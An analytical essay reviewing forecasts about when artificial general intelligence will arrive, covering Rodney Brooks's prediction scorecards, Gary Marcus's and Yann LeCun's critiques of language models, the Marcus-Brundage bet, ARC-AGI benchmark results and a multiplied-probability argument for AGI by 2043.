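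*Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), his first review, coloured accurate predictions green, overly pessimistic ones red, and overly optimistic ones blue. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" turns green if the event has not happened by the end of 2027, no matter how long it then takes. Most of his entries are of this type, and the earlier the date, the safer the prediction. A green mark therefore shows that Brooks was not too pessimistic, the charge his critics made in 2018, but not that he knew when the event would happen.

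### What he predicted about AI

None of the 14 entries on robotics and AI mentions AGI. These come closest to it or to human-level physical skill:

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Arrived in 2023: large language models |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory: no earlier than 2023. In use: 2025 | Too optimistic |
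| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Very slow progress on jointed hands |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Laboratory: no earlier than 2026. Expensive product: 2030. Affordable: 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
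| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | Not in his lifetime | Open |

Brooks thinks of AGI as an agent that lives in the world much as an animal or a person does, so he cares about physical abilities such as climbing stairs and using door handles. AGI in the usual sense could exist while the doglike robot and the household robot were still decades away.

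In his most direct statement about general intelligence, below the table, Brooks wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people can do, and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He put the field less than 1 per cent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted that he had made the percentage up and might have inflated it tenfold. It therefore can't support any date, although in Hanson's formula, 1 per cent in the 62 years since the Dartmouth workshop would leave about 6,100 years to go.

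The remark about point solutions has held up worse than anything in the table. ChatGPT appeared less than five years later, and a general-purpose language model isn't a point solution, even if it isn't AGI. Brooks gave the remark no date, so it has no row in his tables and no colour.

### Why he expected slow progress

Brooks had set out his reasons a few months earlier in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). He accepted that AGI was possible in principle, but thought it was much further away than most pundits did and wondered whether people were clever enough to build it. He blamed overconfident forecasts on seven mistakes, three of which matter most here.

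One mistake is to infer general competence from a single performance. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. People assume that a program that gives the same description has this knowledge too. The image-labelling programs of 2017 had none of it and could not answer questions at all.

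Language models that accept images can now answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions. The warning is still useful because these models can do well on a hard task and fail on an easier one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) applies the warning to their fluency, which would be a sign of real intelligence in a person. Brooks had a similar experience when he first used ChatGPT, which gave him detailed instructions for adapting a program to Apple's new chips. The instructions included plausible names for the library functions he needed, but those functions did not exist.

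Another mistake is to assume that rapid growth will continue. Brooks used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod had for about $400. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. Customers had stopped asking for more once their whole music collection fitted. Growth can also run into a physical limit, or may never have been exponential. Brooks thought AI's growth had never been exponential, because deep learning had taken thirty years to develop and he regarded its success as an isolated event.

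That was a reasonable reading in 2017, when there had been one burst of progress lasting about five years. Language models have since improved fairly steadily over many releases, which is better evidence of a trend. The trend may still not last, especially as each generation has cost much more to train.

To show how far AI was from improving itself, Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He was probably right in 2017, but language models closed that gap within a few years and can now explain and correct much longer programs.

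The third mistake, underestimating how long it takes to put a technology into wide use, became the centre of his later argument.

### The January 2026 scorecard

In his second review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) worried that he had been too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

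Brooks says he nearly made a wrong prediction in 2018 about when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing Bitcoin. His biggest surprise was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by 2026.

Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes". He had predicted that a new big thing would gain general acceptance no earlier than 2023, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. Language models fitted both conditions, and Google researchers had published the design behind them in June 2017. But he had not known what the big thing would be, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI.

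Brooks deserves only part of the credit he takes. The entry said "beyond deep learning", but language models are deep learning, as he explains in the same scorecard. When a reader objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant only that its hype would fade and something else would become the new showpiece. Language models make the prediction right in that sense, but wrong on the plainer reading that AI needed a different method to make its next large advance.

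Brooks graded himself more harshly on conversation. ChatGPT could talk without falling into obvious patterns, but Brooks thought it lacked a lasting memory and would need some mechanism beyond the text of the current conversation. In 2024, OpenAI had begun giving ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations. That memory falls far short of the coherent companion Brooks had in mind, but it satisfies more of his 2018 wording than he acknowledges.

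One of his warnings outside the tables has not come true so far. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him as saying that another AI winter may be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, companies are investing far more in AI. Brooks said only that a winter may be close, and one could still come.

### Driverless taxis

The cars section contains his best-known successes and his most disputable mark. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. In 2025 the share was under 8.5 per cent. He also keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives made by 2017. The dates for eighteen have passed, and by Brooks's count none of those forecasts came true.

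The disputed prediction concerns a driverless taxi service in a major American city that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even if only within a limited area. Brooks expected it no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he did not count the prediction as failed, because he had created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where the public thinks a technology has arrived but people are still helping it behind the scenes.

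Waymo's cars rely on people. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The company said its cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this, and that the requests had piled up. Brooks also complains that the cars rarely drop him at his door.

Brooks had already set this condition in January 2019, before Waymo offered the San Francisco service, when he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's remote staff advise the car rather than steer it, so whether the service meets the condition depends on what "operating" means. Brooks had also said in 2018 that his milestones referred to sustainable businesses, and Waymo's revenue of about $350 million a year does not show that it makes a profit. A passenger who only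 wants a ride without a driver would reasonably say that Brooks was eight years too pessimistic.

A smaller problem is that Brooks gives two dates for an easier prediction, about a taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day. He gave the date as no earlier than 2022 in the original post and the 2019 review, but the 2026 tables list 2021, although he states that he has not changed the dates. Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, before either date. Here too, the mark he gives his prediction depends on not counting cars that have remote help.

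### Retiring the tables

In late July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks dropped the long tables from his annual reviews. He explained that few of the remaining dates fall close together and that several technologies had developed in ways nobody expected in 2018. For example, "flying car" now usually means an electric helicopter that can't drive on a road.

Brooks first settled seven predictions early, six of them in his favour. He admitted he had been too optimistic in expecting tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He counted himself right that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote helpers, which made this test harder for him. Waymo had operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027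 to prove him wrong. That left 19 predictions open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime".

Brooks will mention those when they come due, but he now concentrates on five predictions that he first posted in March 2025 and that run to the start of 2036:

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems rather than do general computing.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.
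- Humanoid robots in practical use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands, and walking ones will be unsafe close to people.
- Researchers will find promising alternatives to today's simple artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- Language models will need a lot of machinery around them to keep them under control, and companies will compete mainly over that machinery.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks pointed out that none of his predictions covers what happens after the ten years. They also don't rule out AGI before 2036. If networks of today's simple neurons turn out to be enough, AGI could arrive while it is still unclear whether better ones can be found.

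### Deployment delay and AGI

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) is Brooks's fullest account of why people expect technologies too soon. He estimated that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build within months. Software then usually needs twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of use at scale. He argued that people see how fast hype builds and expect the other stages to be as fast.

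Brooks gives persuasive examples of slow adoption. Engineers defined a new version of the internet's addressing system in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. There was no technical obstacle to switching, but in 2014 the old version still carried 99 per cent of traffic. Brooks admitted that, under his own rules, he would have expected the switch by about 2010. Self-driving cars have taken even longer. A van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway in 1987, and nearly forty years later driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

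When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks answered that everyone thinks their own time is special and compared the idea to waiting for Jesus to return. That explains why people might want to believe it, but doesn't show that they are wrong. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years, far faster than his twenty-year rule for software. His case is stronger for businesses, which have to reorganise their work before a new tool changes much.

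Even if Brooks is right about adoption, that has little bearing on when somebody will build AGI, because a laboratory could have it running before most firms decide to buy it. His success in forecasting car sales and taxi services shows that he understands factories, regulators and customers, and is a good reason to discount company promises about how soon AGI will transform the economy. His record on what AI systems can do is mixed. He was right to expect slow progress in robotics, where he has the most experience, but wrong to expect only point solutions from software. The robotics record supports a late date for HLMI, which includes physical work, much more strongly than a late date for AGI.

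His research time scale is more relevant, and it allows AGI within a career. If AGI needs an idea that somebody first has in 2026, ten to twenty years of research would produce a laboratory demonstration between 2036 and 2046, well before 2066. If the idea took sixty years to mature, as Brooks says language models did, the demonstration would come in 2086. If the idea is already in a published paper, as he correctly said in 2018 of the next big thing, some of that time has passed.

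## Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun: language models lack necessary abilities

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun agree with Brooks that AGI needs something beyond today's language models, and each has said what he thinks is missing. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who sold an AI company to Uber. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found a company based on his proposed alternative.

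They argue in much the same steps:

- General intelligence requires certain abilities, such as planning and coping reliably with unfamiliar situations.
- Language models don't have these abilities.
- More data and more computation won't supply them.
- Somebody therefore has to find a new method, which will take years.

Neither Marcus nor LeCun thinks AGI is impossible. A person could accept every step of their argument and still expect AGI within their working life, because researchers might soon find the missing idea.

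Marcus and LeCun have given fairly near dates for AGI. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, and he has since ruled out 2026 and 2027. Early in 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, but later that year he said it might take years or a decade. A decade from 2024 is 2034, when a researcher who starts in 2026 will be eight years into a career.

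### Marcus: rules that hold for every case

In 1998 Marcus described an experiment in which he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he then tested it on an odd number, the network still put a 0 at the end. A person would see that the rule is to repeat the number. The network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and its training examples never had a 1 in the last place.

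Language models can copy odd numbers, but Marcus thinks the weakness persists in subtler forms. In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that AI systems often go wrong when a task differs from their training, and gave the example of programs that draw five hands when someone asks for three (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*). He wants machines that reason reliably with abstract rules and get facts right.

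Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. For example, a network might turn a contract's payment terms into a formula, and an ordinary program would then calculate what each side owes. The program wouldn't make arithmetic mistakes, though the network could still misread the contract. He also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind program that only predicts the structure of molecules.

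Marcus was delighted when Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, publicly saluted him for his arguments about the limits of language models. Their agreement that language models are not enough doesn't mean Sutton supports Marcus's remedy. *The Bitter Lesson* warned researchers against building their own knowledge into programs, and writing symbolic rules by hand is a way of doing that.

### LeCun: learning how the world behaves

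LeCun says language models lack, or have only in a primitive form, an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He thinks larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need "world models" instead. Oracore.dev's *Why Jensen Huang Is Wrong About AGI Being Achieved* also reports this view.

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change, including what will happen if the system acts. A robot holding a full cup of coffee could use one to predict that tilting it will spill the coffee, and choose another movement. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed training such networks largely on video. They would predict a compressed description of the next frame rather than every pixel, keeping what matters, such as where a car is heading, and leaving out unpredictable detail, such as the movement of leaves.

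LeCun supports this with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of 2024 learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, roughly a fiftieth as much. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine what a child knows.

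But much of the data the eyes send is repetition, and people who are blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else with far less of it. They do have touch, hearing and a body that acts on the world, so LeCun could still be right that intelligence needs some contact with physical things, though the number of bytes doesn't establish this.

He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong, because a language model produces one word or part of a word at a time. If each has a 1 per cent chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that 500 in a row stay on course is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Newer models often correct their own mistakes partway through an answer, and now finish far longer tasks than this formula would allow at any plausible error rate.

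### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers increase data, computation and network size. Marcus argued that these "scaling laws" were only observations, like the trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, and could stop holding. He also argued that scaling would not solve core problems, such as unreliability.

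The title now looks wrong, because over the next four years systems based on deep learning learned to hold conversations, write software and contribute to research mathematics. The claim about reliability has held up better, since the best models still invent facts.

Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into an idea he had long thought unlikely to succeed, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Most researchers who answered a 2025 survey also doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Marcus saw further confirmation that August, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. One reply, *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, accepted that GPT-5 was only a small improvement on OpenAI's previous models, but argued that it was a very large improvement on the original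 GPT-4 and that one disappointing model from one company would not mean major progress was years away.

Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. AGI did not arrive, models kept inventing facts, and "agents" (models that carry out tasks on a computer) remained unreliable. These were good predictions, but some were safe, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates.

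His forecasts for 2026 were riskier. He thought Wall Street had begun to lose confidence in generative AI and that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. In August 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106 per cent from a year earlier, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

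Marcus also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also had an obvious commercial interest in the claim.

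Someone can be right that AGI hasn't arrived and still be wrong about the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Experts, the public and forecasters with excellent records had mostly expected too little progress, while leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

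At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage can expect to come out ahead only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. They added that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

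A panel of judges will decide the bet. Success must be technically feasible at a modest cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten separate systems would not count. The bet excludes physical work.

| Task | Level | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
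| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives | Ordinary adult | Probably close |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Accuracy in doubt |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Partial evidence |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Promising, but accuracy in doubt |
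| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Expert | Long programs, but not reliably bug-free |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The most able people | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most able people | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most able people | Disputed |
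| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The most able people | Probably close |

The last column is an informal judgment, since the judges have not ruled and few published tests match the tasks closely. Marcus wrote in his review of 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any. In September 2026 he thought Astra might solve one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

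Invented facts are the main obstacle to the biographies and the legal briefs. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent, changed it to 2 per cent on launch day and later changed it back. On a separate knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the rate was 51 per cent, down from 92. The two tests measure different things, but neither result suggests that a judge could trust every sentence of an obituary. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes someone at Harvey, a legal AI company, saying that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", but the remark comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

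The case that AI has made a scientific discovery rests mostly on mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes mid-year news of dozens of specialised theorems "falling to AI". In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to put it into a form a computer could check. AGI Society notes that other mathematicians still had to examine it. Even if the proof is correct, the judges might not accept it, because they could say that it answers an old question without shifting a scientific paradigm. Astra's part is better evidence for the proof-checking task, although the bet's clarified rules suggest that an AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20.

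To meet the requirement of eight tasks, an AI that can write neither a Pulitzer-calibre book nor an Oscar-calibre screenplay must succeed at everything else on the list, including bug-free code and the Nobel-calibre discovery. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). The same page listed a 99 per cent chance that AI would pass the novel task before 2030.

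A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that AGI does not exist. Roytburg says the list makes the intelligence of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes the list because several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Success on eight tasks would be much more informative, and both men agreed in advance that it would be strong evidence of generality.

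### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from very few examples, which he thought existing systems lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet later called language models a dead end on the way to AGI. He also said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

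Results on Chollet's first test support the claim that bigger models alone would not be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), by the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, reports that models trained only to predict text still do badly on that first test. Scores rose when OpenAI trained models, first o1 and then o3, to work through a problem in steps before answering.

That was a new method, and Marcus and LeCun had said AGI would need new methods. But it took about two years to develop, from 2022, when researchers first got models to write out their reasoning, to 2024, when OpenAI released o1. It also built on language models rather than replacing them. If the remaining problems are like this one, the need for new ideas is a weak reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

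In March 2025 the foundation released a second version, whose puzzles took people about five minutes on average instead of thirty seconds. The winner of that year's competition, a small model from an Nvidia team, scored 24 per cent. Large commercial models soon did much better, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 per cent.

The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this rise. The puzzles store colours as numbers, and while checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation saw it correctly treat 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt did not explain the code or mention ARC-AGI. The model had presumably seen many of these puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones. A high score is then much weaker evidence of how well the model would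 learn something new.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions, and has to discover both the controls and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level,

score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the AI took)²

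An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and each level's score is capped.

The foundation says that people can solve all the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, not that an average person could finish them all. At release, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

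Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model receives and can remember.

The standard harness discarded Astra's hidden reasoning after each request, so Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and condense long conversations. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting. Most of its failures with the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had worked out, rather than from being unable to work it out.

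The standard score is the right one for comparing models. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8 per cent on that measure, and TNW admits that it wrongly compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 per cent. The higher score is more useful for judging what Astra can do in practice. Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says it relies on documented features that any customer can use.

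The foundation originally refused to use any harness for official scores, because a harness's designers could build their own solutions into it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a specially built harness and 97.1 per cent with it, but in another it scored zero with or without it. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory and, according to the foundation, contains no strategies for the games. The foundation now reports both scores, although it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

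Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. Before launch, the foundation expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, and it now acknowledges that this was wrong. People remain much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game tried, plus $5 for each one completed.

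### Does passing the test mean having the ability?

Chollet had said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, said there was not enough evidence to call it AGI "yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

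Marcus makes a broader objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The paper argues that people who infer AGI from test results confuse "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" with intelligence itself. A model that passes a test may therefore still fail on other work, a serious concern that people can check. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

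The objection could also mean that a machine would only approximate intelligence, however well it performed. That might matter to a philosopher, but it wouldn't affect a forecast of when machines will be able to do people's intellectual work.

Astra's results also bear on the remedies. When ARC Prize let Astra run code it had written, Astra built a set of tools for each game. For one maze game, these included a program that found routes and another that modelled the moving patrols. Marcus could call this a neurosymbolic system, since a neural network is working with explicit rules. But the network wrote the rules itself, so people did not have to design the symbolic part.

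LeCun's claim about planning also looks weaker, because Astra predicted the effects of its actions and planned several moves ahead. The result does little to weaken his claim about the physical world. The games are turn-based and have no physical objects to handle, so a system could master all of them and still be unable to carry a full cup across a kitchen.

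## Two formal arguments: ten multiplied probabilities and a proof of intractability

Marcus and LeCun base their doubts on particular abilities that language models lack, but other sceptics have used more formal methods. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and put the chance of a very demanding form of AGI by 2043 at about 0.4 per cent. In 2024 Iris van Rooij of Radboud University and five colleagues published what they consider a mathematical proof that training a machine on data cannot feasibly produce a human-like mind.

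### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used an Open Philanthropy essay contest's definition of "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is close to HLMI and includes physical work. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker. The definition excludes an AI that is smarter than people but expensive, as well as a cheap one that is bad at some jobs.

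They then estimated the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column gives the running product of these estimates.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
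| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low result even when each step is likely. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent. Here most of the reduction comes from the five technical steps, which multiply to about 1.1 per cent, while the other five multiply to 38 per cent.

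Changing a few of the estimates makes a large difference:

| Cumulative change | Result |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.4% |
| Raise algorithms from 60% to 90% | 0.6% |
| Also raise fast learning from 40% to 80% | 1.2% |
| Also raise low running costs from 16% to 80% | 6% |
| Also raise chips and power from 46% to 92% | 12% |
| Also drop the robots, which AGI in the usual sense does not need | 20% |

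Someone more optimistic about four technical questions therefore gets a result thirty times as high with the same method and the same estimates about regulation and disasters.

The forecast, which ends in 2043, also covers only the first 17 years of a 40-year research career that starts in 2026. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as people, and that they expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the next few decades.

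### Does AGI need every step?

Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that several steps all succeed, as long as each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose two steps each have a 40 per cent chance when considered separately, but success at the first would attract enough money and talent to raise the second's chance to 90 per cent. The chance of both is 36 per cent, but multiplying the separate estimates gives 16 per cent. Over ten steps, such errors can make a likely event look almost impossible.

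Sanders replied to this objection in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. He said the estimates already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that some would otherwise have been far lower, because progress towards AGI would speed up the later steps. It is hard to tell whether he and Allyn-Feuer raised them enough, but their 46 per cent for chips and power, for example, seems low. That estimate assumes that AGI exists, learns quickly, costs less than $25 an hour to run and has good robots to control. Companies would then have an enormous incentive to build factories and power stations, and machines to help them do it.

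A commenter whom Sanders addressed as Paul made a more serious objection, which applies even if every estimate is correct. He called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things to happen together. Success in one area can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more intelligent machine can get more out of a clumsy robot. Paul compared the method to adding five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The chance is one half, but requiring each quantity to be above average gives 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent.

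Sanders replied again that the estimates were conditional, but that doesn't answer the objection. Multiplying conditional estimates gives the chance that all ten steps happen, which equals the chance of transformative AGI only if every step is necessary.

Paul later admitted that he had been unfair on one point, because the paper did consider algorithms more efficient than the brain when it estimated running costs. But he was then unsure what the 60 per cent for algorithms meant. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Under that definition, however, the cost of computing affects two of the ten steps. Whether researchers already have the algorithms for AGI depends on how much computing they can use. Another commenter gave the methods of 2023 about an 80 per cent chance of producing AGI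 in a physically impossible training run of 10⁵⁰ operations.

The estimates about disasters also depend on the technical ones. Sanders said that the 70 per cent for wars was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars would not cause such a delay. He thought that AGI, if it came at all, would probably come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would make it miss the deadline. If it came in 2032, a war in 2038 would be too late to stop it. Anyone who raises the technical estimates should therefore also raise the chances that disasters won't delay AGI past 2043, so the 12 and 20 per cent in the table are too low on their own assumptions.

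Sanders thought the main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up AI research, and Paul agreed.

### Learning speed and running costs since 2023

Sanders gave the fast-learning step only 40 per cent because some skills can only be practised slowly. AlphaZero could play millions of games of chess against itself because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and determine who won, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, and people have to check many of its decisions. Sanders also couldn't imagine how a program could become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once.

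Paul replied that people learn to operate unfamiliar machinery within tens of hours, and that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel. He thought that if a machine could learn as well as a person, training it would probably take less than two years.

Progress since then supports Sanders's distinction. Language models have improved especially quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, while household robots have hardly advanced. But Astra's results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 show that a trained model can learn at least some new tasks quickly. An estimate of 40 per cent now looks too low for intellectual work, though it may be about right for physical skills such as swimming.

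The estimate for running costs matters most because it is the lowest of the ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that costs would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They based this partly on the brain's useful computation, which, as Paul read the paper, they put at between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵. If each chip rented for $2.50 an hour, the million chips needed for the higher figure would cost $2.5 million an hour, 100,000 times the $25 limit.

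Paul thought the comparison with the brain had already failed where people could test it. If it were right, matching human vision would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on a range of visual tests. Sanders said he didn't believe that a machine had to simulate neurons precisely to be as useful as a brain, but Paul still couldn't see where the estimate came from.

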